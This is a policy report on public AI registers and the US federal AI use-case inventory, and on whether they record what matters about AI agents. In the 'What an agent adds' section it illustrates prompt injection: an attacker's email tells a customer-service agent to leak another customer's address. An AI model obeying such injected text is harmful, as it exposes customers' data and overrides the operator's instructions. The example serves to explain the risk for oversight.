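# Do Government AI Inventories Capture the Risks of AI Agents?

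## What AI inventories record and what is different about agents

In a public register of AI systems, a government body lists the systems it uses and answers a fixed set of questions about each one. Cities and some national governments call this an algorithm register. US federal agencies compile an AI use-case inventory, a yearly list of their AI uses that they must publish, with exceptions. An entry is one listed system or use. A field is one of the questions, such as who supplied the software or what data it was trained on.

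The first registers date from 2020, when the systems on them were mostly chatbots and programs that sorted reports or estimated probabilities. An AI agent pursues a task over several steps by operating software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. The harm an agent could do depends on which tools it can operate, whose accounts it works through and what text it reads. If the register's form has no fields for these facts, a government can list every agent it runs and still leave them out.

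### A parking chatbot in Helsinki

The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* entry is an example of a careful inventory entry. The chatbot answers questions about parking on the city's website in Finnish, Swedish and English. IBM supplies the software and runs it from a data centre in Frankfurt. City staff collected sample questions from their customer-service experts to train the model to recognise what a customer is asking about. The chatbot then replies using a scripted discussion path and open city data, such as the boundaries of payment zones.

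Under "human oversight", the entry records that staff read the conversation logs and write new paths for questions the chatbot could not answer. Under "risk management", it lists three risks. Customers may type in unnecessary personal data, so an automatic function deletes social security numbers and email addresses from the logs. Wrong advice may lead to a parking fine, which the customer can contest with the city. Attackers may try to knock the service offline, and the supplier is responsible for handling such attacks.

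The inventory entry covers most of what a resident would want to know about this system. The chatbot reads map data and answers questions, and the worst risk listed is a fine that can be refunded.

### Where the lists come from

On September 28, 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to launch AI registers. Floridi (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, counted five entries in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam. Helsinki had four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection (The Next Web, 2020). Amsterdam had an automated parking control system, a tool that analysed residents' reports about public space, and an algorithm that calculated the probability that a holiday rental was illegal.

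In their white paper, the Cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki proposed that every government publish the same information about each of its algorithms: its purpose and whom it affects, who is accountable for it, which data it uses and how it processes them, how the government guards against discrimination, how people supervise the system, what could go wrong and how staff limit the damage, and, where relevant, how the system reaches its results. The headings of the parking entry closely follow this list.

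The Dutch national register opened on December 21, 2022. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), A.C. van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that this was a first version and that she expected registration to become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest. In September 2025 E. van Marum, who then held the same post, wrote in the ministry's letter of the same title (2025) that the time was not yet right for a legal duty. Ministries had by then promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. Even without a legal duty, the register grew from 675 entries in January 2025, according to van Marum's letter, to 1,450 in June 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Dashboard* (2026). The dashboard also shows 513 affiliated organisations, but many of the affiliated municipalities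 have published nothing. Amsterdam, which merged its own register into the national one in January 2025, accounts for 69 entries.

*Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump signed in December 2020, required each U.S. federal agency to list its non-classified and non-sensitive AI uses every year. The order excluded defence and intelligence, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act. The act's inventory section, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022) in the U.S. Code, limits the requirement to five years, so it lapses in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

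The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies are run, writes the detailed rules. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, April 2025). They require every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to inventory its uses of AI at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version.

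OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) added consolidated reporting for twenty common uses of commercial AI, such as summarising long reports or sorting incoming email. An agency may certify that such a use exists instead of writing a separate entry for it. The guidance defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI serves an agency's mission, so a single product can appear in several entries.

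The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* put the 2024 total at 2,133 after late additions, so the inventory grew by about 69 percent. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* said it had more than doubled, which is true only if the 2025 total is compared with the 1,700 or so uses that the government first published for 2024.

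### What the lists are for

Governments give several reasons for keeping AI inventories, and an inventory can serve one of them well and another badly. The 2020 executive order had three. After finishing an inventory, agencies had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it. Within the same 120 days, they also had to plan how to fix or retire any AI that broke the order's principles.

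The reason officials give most often for keeping AI inventories is to inform the public. According to the Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register*, openness about algorithms lets citizens, organisations and the media check whether government follows the law. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) traces the Dutch demand for openness to the childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used automated systems without adequate oversight. Helsinki's motive was more preventive. Pasi Rautio, who led the city's work on data and AI, told Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, that wide use of AI depended on keeping residents' trust.

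Floridi went further and argued that it does not matter whether anyone reads the registers, because officials behave better when somebody might be watching. That is possible, but only for officials who think a reader is likely, and they would gradually stop thinking so if nobody visited the register. He also doubted that openness alone could build trust, and wanted the feedback channel to have "real teeth".

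An inventory also helps a government keep track of the AI it uses. Each federal agency has a chief AI officer who maintains its inventory, and agencies can search one another's lists for software to reuse. Lisette Kalshoven, head of Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, told Digital Government that openness pushes an organisation "to stay critical" of its own algorithms. An internal list needs more detail than a public one, and some of that detail is unsafe to publish. OMB therefore receives the full inventory, while the public gets the part that agencies can lawfully release. The government may or may not know what is missing from the public version.

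The remaining purpose is to trigger safeguards for risky uses. M-25-21 requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights, safety, access to public services, critical infrastructure or information that the government has marked as sensitive. An agency with a high-impact use must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment that an independent reviewer inside the agency has read, monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI. Short, limited pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

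Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, about one in eight of those listed. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, including a tool for summarising clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre. The safeguards apply to any use an agency decides is high-impact, even if it is missing from the inventory. The inventory lets outsiders see what the agency decided. If an agency did not inventory a use, it probably did not consider whether the use was high-impact either.

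Security approval is a separate process. A federal information system needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision that its security is good enough for use, and OMB kept that process alongside the new AI rules.

### What an agent adds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived. Without any employee's involvement, the agent reads the email, looks up the order in the shop's database, finds that the courier lost the parcel, opens a case with the returns department and writes back with the case number.

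Three things let the agent do this job, and each can cause trouble. Tool access covers which programs, databases and services the agent can use, and whether it can change things in them or only read them. This agent can read orders, create cases and send email. A credential is the account, key or token, with its permissions, that lets the agent act in another system. The shop might give the agent an account that opens only the order of the customer who is writing or, because it is quicker to set up, one that opens every order the shop has ever taken. Customers would not normally notice the difference.

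The agent also has to read messages from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, text the model reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the model then follows. An attacker could email the shop about a missing parcel and add a line telling the agent to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The shop's instructions and the attacker's email both reach the model as text, so the model may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the shop's. The attack reveals very little if the agent's account can open only one order, but it may reveal the whole customer file if the agent has the wider account.

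The danger therefore depends on both how much untrusted content an agent reads and what it could do if it followed instructions in that content. We can call this combination injection exposure. An agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers but can only draft replies for an employee to check has modest exposure. So does an agent with broad permissions that reads only documents written by its own administrators. If the first agent had the second one's permissions, its exposure would be large, even though its purpose, supplier and training data would be the same. An inventory form that covered only those three would not record the change.

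Federal policy covers part of this risk. M-25-21 names "adversarial evasion or manipulation" of AI as a source of risk and gives the example of someone inducing an AI to misclassify an input. An injected instruction that made an agent close a benefits case would fit that description. But the memorandum's definition of risk excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used as inputs to AI models. The risk of an agent sending out customer records on an attacker's instruction therefore falls at least partly to the people who handle the ATO.

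### Four tests for a list

Complaints about a register often mix up several different faults. Suppose a city uses 100 AI systems and has listed 60 of them. Its form has 20 required fields, and staff have filled in 600 of the 1,200 fields across the 60 entries. Some of the listed systems are agents, but the form has no field for what an agent has permission to do. Fifteen of the 60 systems have changed since anybody edited their entries.

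| Test | Question | The invented city | What one needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the systems in use have an entry? | 60% | A second source, such as purchasing records |
| Completeness | What share of required fields have an answer? | 50% | The published list |
| Expressiveness | Does the form have a place for a given fact? | For agents' permissions, no | The blank form |
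| Currency | What share of entries describe the system as it runs now? | 75% | A look at the live systems |

A full inventory of the city's systems would have 2,000 answers, and this one has 600, or 30 percent. That figure does not show how the missing answers are distributed, and neither does the completeness score, which is 50 percent whether staff half-finished all 60 entries or completed 30 and left the other 30 as bare names. A neighbouring city that lists ten of its 100 systems and fills in every field scores 100 percent for completeness and 10 percent for coverage, so anyone who compared only the published lists would prefer the neighbour.

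Suppose the first city now lists all 100 systems and fills in all 2,000 fields, so its coverage and completeness are perfect. A resident still cannot find out which agents can change a record, because the form has no field for this. More diligence would not fix the problem, since the form itself has to be rewritten. An official can volunteer the information in a free-text field meant for something else, and the 2025 federal form has several of those among its 32 possible fields. But a thousand entries are hard to compare when the information depends on each official's initiative.

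Real registers have the same faults. The Dutch government's national register lists an algorithm, still in development, for selecting bars and restaurants for checks under the alcohol licensing law. The entry labels it a "High-Risk AI-system", but the "Impact assessment" field is marked "Field not filled in." The entry counts towards coverage but fails on completeness because it omits the information a reader would most want.

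It is harder to judge from outside whether an inventory is up to date, though some entries are visibly outdated. In *Get to know AI Register*, the City of Helsinki promises residents "understandable and up-to-date information". Yet one of the nine systems in the city's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* is an outdoors chatbot marked as no longer in use, while the description below that notice still lists it as in use on the sports and recreation website. The entry for the library system, which the city introduced in May 2019, still places it in "the deployment phase".

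An outdated inventory entry matters more for an agent than for a retired chatbot, where it does little harm. An administrator can connect a new tool or widen the permissions of the agent's account in an afternoon, making the agent riskier than its entry indicates. Federal agencies must update their inventories once a year, and OMB encourages more frequent updates.

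## Information requests and audits: what municipal registers leave out

Measuring a register's coverage requires comparing it with a second source. In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, tried this with the ten largest municipalities in the Netherlands, using the country's freedom-of-information law.

### Ten cities, eleven algorithms

The law gives access only to existing documents, so a requester cannot demand a list of algorithms from a city that has never drawn one up. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, therefore requested impact assessments, in which a city assesses an algorithm's risks before using it. European data-protection law requires an assessment whenever the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, so a city that profiles its residents should have one. The requests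 covered algorithms used at any time since January 2022 to detect fraud or build risk profiles, in social services or in enforcement. Bagchi chose these because they intrude most on residents' lives.

A city has four weeks to decide on an information request, or six if it extends the deadline. Only Nijmegen released its documents in time.

| City | Entries in the national register, 2025 | Response to the request |
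|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | No reply, then some documents after seven months |
| Groningen | 15 | Documents, after more than six weeks |
| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
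| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | No documents after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Documents, on time |

Rotterdam ignored a formal warning that it was breaking the law, then published some documents without telling Bits of Freedom. The documents came too late for the study, which therefore covers eleven algorithms from Amsterdam, Utrecht, Groningen and Nijmegen. Most were simple filters, such as one that picks out welfare recipients whose assets exceed the legal limit. Seven were meant to detect rule-breaking and four to help people, for instance by spotting debts early. None made decisions without an official's involvement.

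The comparison showed several omissions from the register. Nijmegen had no entries, yet it had documents to send. Tilburg used algorithms of the kind Bagchi asked about, but none of its thirteen entries was for fraud detection or profiling. Breda's register page was also empty, although the investigative outlet Follow the Money had revealed in 2024 that the city had searched residents' data for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis.

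Rotterdam is the only city where the register's coverage can be estimated as a percentage. The city's audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, while the register had 18 entries. Even if all 18 were among the 60, the register would cover no more than 30 percent of them. This figure is rough because Rotterdam may have retired some of the 60 before Bagchi counted the entries.

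Amsterdam did much better. It had registered both Smart Check, an abandoned tool for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and DIAfragma, which combines data about poor households to find people who could get more support. The register's overview of DIAfragma lists a privacy assessment and an ethics guide. The minutes that Bagchi obtained show that officials were still looking for a legal basis and thought they were ahead of the legislature. Residents could have learned from the register that an assessment existed, but they would have needed an information request to learn what had worried the people who wrote it.

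### What a request cannot find

An information request can prove that a register is incomplete if it turns up a document about an unlisted algorithm, but finding no such document doesn't prove that the register is complete. Tilburg had no impact assessments to send, and would have looked like a city without algorithms if it had not been willing to talk about the ones it had.

Eindhoven's reply is harder to interpret. The city first wanted to suspend the request as too large, and said that only one employee knew about the algorithms in question. A month later it said it used no such algorithms. Bagchi suspected that Eindhoven had wanted to refuse from the start. Alternatively, nobody there may have known the answer until someone checked, which would be a worse sign for the register.

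Information requests cannot reveal systems that the city itself does not know about. If a department switches on an AI feature in software it already owns and tells nobody, there may be no assessment to request and no register entry to compare it with. The ten requests also covered only fraud detection and risk profiling, so they do not show how many chatbots or agents the cities run. The eleven algorithms are too few and too specialised to estimate a coverage rate for Dutch cities as a whole.

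### Why cities leave systems out

The simplest explanation for these omissions is that registration is voluntary. Nijmegen told its council in May 2024 that it would join the register but had still published nothing when Bagchi checked. Earlier that year, four large cities had supplied 118 of the register's 291 entries, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). About forty other municipalities had between one and five entries each, and the great majority had none.

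The official advice to cities that want to register their algorithms is to list at least those that are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act and those that directly affect residents, but each city decides for itself which algorithms fit those categories. Some cities list parking enforcement or the automatic face check for passports and others do not, although nearly all of them use both.

Many cities also lack the necessary staff or records. Bagchi found that a striking number struggled even to establish which high-impact algorithms they used. Reliance on temporary staff makes this worse because they take undocumented knowledge with them when they leave. Open State Foundation similarly blamed a lack of knowledge and control in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), and added that public bodies were waiting for one another to take the lead. It estimated that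 the register was about 2 percent complete after two years, though the exact figure is unknown because nobody has counted all the government's algorithms.

Some omissions are deliberate. Utrecht withheld details of how it selects landlords for inspection, because bad landlords could use them to avoid being caught. Bagchi accepts this argument in some cases but found that cities also used it without explaining what harm openness would do.

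Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* calls for compulsory registration of high-impact algorithms, which parliament has discussed but not enacted. Bagchi argues that a voluntary register misleads readers because a city with an empty page appears to use no algorithms, when it may not have bothered to register them. Bagchi also wants cities to publish their impact assessments routinely, so that officials do not have to find and redact them each time somebody asks.

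A legal duty would deal with the empty pages in Breda and Nijmegen. It would do less about unclear definitions, and nothing by itself about systems that officials have lost track of.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki now

In April 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page had 61 entries: 45 for algorithms in use, 11 for retired algorithms and five for those in development. That was five fewer than Bagchi had counted the year before, so at least five entries had disappeared. By June the total had risen to 69.

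For 33 of the 61 entries, the overview has "Field not filled in" where the impact assessment should be. Most of these cover tools such as a groundwater model or a program that locates lampposts, which may not need an assessment. But 11 carry the label "Impactful algorithms", and five of those are in use. One compares faces when people register as non-residents, to catch anyone using a lookalike's papers. Another recognises advertisements in images so that the city can tax them. A reader cannot tell whether the city skipped the assessment or did one and forgot to mention it. When Algoritmeregister staff interviewed users of the national register, fewer empty and badly completed fields came first among the improvements users wanted.

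City staff last edited 58 of the 61 entries between September 9 and 17, 2025, and the other three earlier that year. This looks like a single cleanup, because the dates would be more spread out if staff updated entries whenever a system changed. By late April 2026, no entry had changed for seven months, even though 45 of the systems were running. Perhaps none of those systems had changed in a way worth recording.

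Helsinki's register has nine entries, only four more than in 2020. Either the city uses little AI or it lists little of what it uses. An information request like Bagchi's would be an easy way to find out which.

### A national count from 2024

Auditors have powers that campaigners lack, and the Netherlands Court of Audit used them to ask 70 national organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 answered, and together they named 433 systems, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 5 percent of those systems, or about 22, had an entry in the Algorithm Register.

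The 433 systems included 167 experiments, which an organisation might reasonably not have registered yet. If we exclude these and assume that every registered system was among the rest, the registered share rises only to about 8 percent. The organisations supplied the list themselves, so it omits any system they forgot, and the true share was probably lower.

The auditors also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems and had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. That incentive can affect which systems are registered, because the ministries' later promise to register AI systems covered only high-risk ones. A ministry can leave a system unregistered without breaking the promise if it decides that the system is not high-risk.

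The 5 percent figure is now out of date, though politicians have kept using it, sometimes wrongly. In questions published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, GroenLinks-PvdA senators cited it as the share of high-risk systems in the register, whereas the Court's summary applies it to all 433 systems. The register has grown since the count, but this does not show how far coverage has improved, because many entries are not for AI and the number of AI systems in government has presumably grown too. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, could classify at least 105 of 670 entries as AI. In 2026 the interior ministry had a target of 1,600 entries and, according to Digital Government, asked the government's internal audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete them. Consistent entries would be easier to compare, but that check would not find systems missing from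 the register.

### New York City, where registration is compulsory

A legal duty to report can make a city's use of algorithms public, as it has in New York. Local Law 35 (text in the legal database AGORA) requires each city agency to report by December 31 every "algorithmic tool" it used at least once in the previous calendar year, and to describe the tool and its purpose. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) then has until the end of March to publish the results. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts New York among the few American cities that disclose exactly which algorithms their agencies use.

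New York City agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, up from 31 in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 55 in 2024, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). All 86 came from 19 of the 58 agencies that took part. The other 39, including the housing authority and the departments of finance, probation and buildings, reported none. New York's list is not strikingly long, even though the law requires it. Amsterdam has about a tenth of the population and lists nearly as many algorithms without a legal duty to do so, though its total includes engineering software that New York's definition would probably exclude.

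Some entries are very informative. The children's services agency lists a model that ranks about 50,000 investigations a year by the likelihood of severe harm to a child, so that a quality team can review about 3,000 of them. The entry includes the source, dates and size of the training data. According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. Other entries give little detail. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) found that the entry for HELIX, the health department's chatbot for staff, had little about what staff ask it, and that the entry for a set of AI security cameras did not make clear where they were.

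A tool must meet three criteria to be listed. It must analyse data with AI, predictive analytics or similar methods; it must make or help make decisions about policy; and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests. Much ordinary AI fails the second or third criterion. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), Alex Foard of OTI told the city council in 2024 that the law's definition of an algorithmic tool excludes some uses of AI and includes some tools that are not AI.

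Agencies seem to apply these criteria differently. The environmental protection department reported using Google's Gemini to make an icon for a noise-complaint app, which is very unlikely to have affected anyone's rights. Others reported that staff wrote social-media captions with ChatGPT. If such uses belong on the list, it would be surprising if 39 agencies had nothing comparable. The total of 86 may therefore include tools that the law does not cover and omit some that it does.

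For the 2025 list, OTI also began asking how autonomous each tool is. The answer can be "informative" (the tool only produces information), "supervised" (it acts with an employee's permission), "monitored" (it acts unless an employee overrides it) or "fully autonomous". The question is useful for agents, but the top category is very broad. OTI's own examples of full autonomy include a chatbot that answers questions about permits and one that grants them, so the category covers both a tool that can mislead an applicant and a tool that can issue a permit to somebody who should not have one.

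### Who checks New York's list

Agencies largely check their own submissions. At the same council hearing, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked whether OTI double-checked them. *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) records Foard's reply that his office often works with agencies to understand what they have sent, but that it is "up to the agency" to identify its tools. OTI asks each agency to certify its results, which gives officials a reason to be careful but cannot reveal tools they have never heard of.

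Auditors for the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined a sample of city agencies for the period from January 2019 to November 2022. They concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The local newspaper The Forum reported that, according to the audit, officials at the buildings department said they had no AI policies because they used no AI. But the department allowed the inspectors who check the facades of tall buildings to use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection the rules required, and did not ask them to report when they did. The department could therefore truthfully report no tools of its own while relying on inspections done partly with AI. It again reported none for 2025.

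The comptroller's office issued a follow-up report on August 27, 2026. DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies use and criticised its reliance on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that, in the auditors' judgment, OTI had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, agencies were not reporting their AI use clearly, and there was still no agreed definition of AI. The audit is good evidence of how the city compiles its inventory but weaker evidence of how much is missing. The auditors did not publish a count of missing tools, so New York's coverage remains unknown.

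The city responded by pointing to the record number of tools in its March report. That does not answer the criticism, because a list can grow every year and still be incomplete. The Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the city council voted in 2025 to create, is more promising. It is supposed to analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and set up a way for the public to complain. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six posts for it, but the city had announced nothing more by the time of the follow-up audit.

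## Audits of the federal inventory: which agencies and systems are missing

The federal government, like New York City, relies on its agencies to report their own AI, and many were slow to start. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites early academic research that found roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published their required inventories. As with the empty register pages of some Dutch cities, a missing inventory did not show that an agency used no AI. OMB's 2025 guidance requires an agency that uses no AI to tell OMB and post a notice saying so.

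### The first audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 major civilian agencies. Twenty of them had submitted a total of 1,241 AI uses to OMB for fiscal year 2022 and made 888 of these public, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Agencies reported that about 200 were in use and almost half were still planned.

Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some answers were missing, and some entries should not have been there. Nine agencies wrongly included a total of 277 research projects, more than a fifth of all entries. Four agencies listed some uses twice. The Departments of Homeland Security and State included items that they later decided were not AI, and State removed 15 entries for this reason.

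The auditors compared each inventory with the instructions for compiling it. This works well for finding entries that do not belong, but it cannot reveal systems that an agency left out. The audit could therefore do little to check the three agencies that reported no AI: the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which was exempt from the executive order) and the Small Business Administration.

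The Small Business Administration's answer now looks doubtful. The agency deployed a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes and later discontinued it, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses but published none. Officials told GAO that, as of March 2025, they had retired or paused these uses or had never deployed them. The agency published an inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. It had seven entries, all for projects in early development, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

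GAO made 35 recommendations in 2023, including one to each of the 15 agencies with faulty inventories. GAO's online tracker lists four as carried out, none of them about inventories. Two concerned programmes that rotate federal employees between jobs, and one concerned the Transportation Department's powers to regulate AI. The fourth asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy. GAO closed it because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set out OMB's tasks and deadlines, but President Trump has since rescinded that order.

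The tracker's notes on the inventory recommendations date from 2024, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that nine of the 15 were still open in July 2025, although all nine agencies had published new inventories for 2024. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had also sent GAO their 2023 inventories as evidence of progress, but the auditors found gaps in both.

### Missing tools at the tax agency

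The best federal evidence on coverage comes from a single agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors read documents and interviewed officials to look for AI missing from the agency's internal inventory, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. Officials said the IRS had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but the auditors found none of these tools in the inventory.

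The auditors looked for examples and did not count every missing tool, so their findings do not give a coverage rate. The tools they found missing may be a small share of the total. But a tool that helps build a criminal case can do a person far more harm than one that summarises meetings, so the share of tools missing can understate how serious the gap is.

In December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and 49 in the public one. Agencies are allowed to leave sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products out of the public inventory, so this difference is not in itself a breach of the rules.

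Many uses also entered the inventory late. The IRS reported ten uses in its first inventory, in August 2022. GAO identified 43 others that the agency had started before then but did not list, even internally, until 2023 or later. If all 43 belonged on the first list, that list covered only about a fifth of the projects under way. Some probably did not belong, because the rules on which technologies to include changed over the period. Officials also said it took time to explain the requirements within the agency.

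The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that identifies possible insider threats among users of its systems. It added the tool to the inventory in June 2025. With the same delay, an AI agent that the IRS began work on today would be added in mid-2029. By then, the legal requirement to keep an inventory will have lapsed unless Congress renews it.

The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to make clearer to staff that every AI use belongs in the inventory. GAO listed the recommendations as open, with a progress letter from the IRS due in autumn 2026.

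Another GAO team came across a missing entry while studying how agencies buy AI. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the auditors picked nine purchases at three civilian agencies, using the public inventories and news reports. Agency leaders suggested one of the nine, a recent use that was not in the public inventory. Because the auditors had used the inventories to find the others, one in nine is not an estimate of how much is missing. They could estimate coverage by sampling AI contracts and checking how many of the systems have entries.

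Agencies do not always have a method for finding their own AI. In 2024, OMB told them to write plans for complying with its AI rules. Nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive, according to research cited by Das and colleagues.

### AI that agencies need not list

The IRS should have listed its criminal investigation tools, at least internally, but much other federal AI is exempt. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories to OMB, and other agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system. The auditors who studied AI purchases saw a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Defense Department. These would add substantially to the federal total, although one "activity" may not correspond to one use case.

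Basic and applied research is also exempt, with three exceptions. An agency must list a research project if its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its transfer into operations. These exceptions are sensible, but officials must judge when research has become preparation for use, and agencies have judged this very differently.

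Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The size of this gap is unknown, but it is harder to justify than the one for defence because OMB's exclusions do not mention DOGE.

### NASA's 407 extra entries

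NASA reported 390 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, 33 for 2023 and 18 for 2024. In 2025 it reported 425, more than any agency except the Department of Health and Human Services. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She attributed the increase to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 list, which led NASA to include research and development uses it had not reported before.

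Changes in how agencies reported research also help to explain the earlier numbers. The first audit found that NASA and eight other agencies had wrongly listed research projects. Before the 2024 inventory, federal officials clarified what counted as research, and NASA told GAO that its total fell as a result. Many of the same projects may have been removed from the inventory and later added back.

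The Department of Energy's total has also risen and fallen. The department attributed an increase in 2023 to a clarification of what counted as research, then reported fewer uses in 2024. Its total rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect greater use of AI, but the earlier changes are a reason not to assume so.

Changes like these can distort the picture of AI use across the government. Agencies made 888 uses public in the first round that GAO audited, but the consolidated list for 2023 had only 710 entries. Agencies are very unlikely to have cut their use of AI by a fifth just as chatbots were becoming popular. In 2025, NASA's new entries made science the most common category in the inventory, although NASA was already using AI for science.

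Other rules affect the totals less visibly. Agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Unlike NASA's research entries, the 2025 rules on consolidated reporting reduced the totals, because agencies no longer needed individual entries for many common commercial uses.

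### Did the inventory grow by 69 percent or 105 percent?

The higher figure comes from GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, which used an early count of 1,757 for 2024. The lower figure uses the 2,133 entries in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* as of January 23, 2025. The 2025 total dates from April 2026, well after the deadline for the 2025 inventory, so it also includes late submissions. This makes the lower figure fairer.

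Taking out the agencies whose totals have swung most with the definition of research lowers the figure further.

| Comparison | 2024 entries | 2025 entries | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Updated 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Updated count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Updated count, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The growth rate in the last row may differ from the true one, because it excludes any real growth at the two agencies and because the change in how commercial AI is treated may have held down the 2025 total at the other agencies. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA."

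Published counts of agencies also differ. GovExec reported 56 "submitting agencies" for 2025, while Brookings found 41 with individual use cases. Both figures can be right if the other 15 submitted only a list of common commercial uses or reported that they had no AI. Das and colleagues found 45 agencies in OMB's separate file on commercial AI, so at least four of them had no individual entries.

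The number of agencies with individual entries in the federal inventory was 41 in both 2024 and 2025. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) compares 41 agencies in 2024 with 56 in 2025, but the 56 include 15 without individual entries. Brookings counted nine agencies that reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine agencies with entries in 2024 must have had none a year later. Some of these may have used only common commercial AI and stopped writing separate entries for it.

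### What the totals can support

Agencies must list AI projects they are still developing and those they have recently retired, so the total of 3,611 entries is not the number of AI systems the government uses, though it is often treated that way. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, built from OMB's data, lists 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses in pre-deployment and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 entries are not in any of these groups. Only about 41 percent of the entries are clearly for AI in use, even with the pilots included. Several entries can also involve the same product. For example, 102 involve a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

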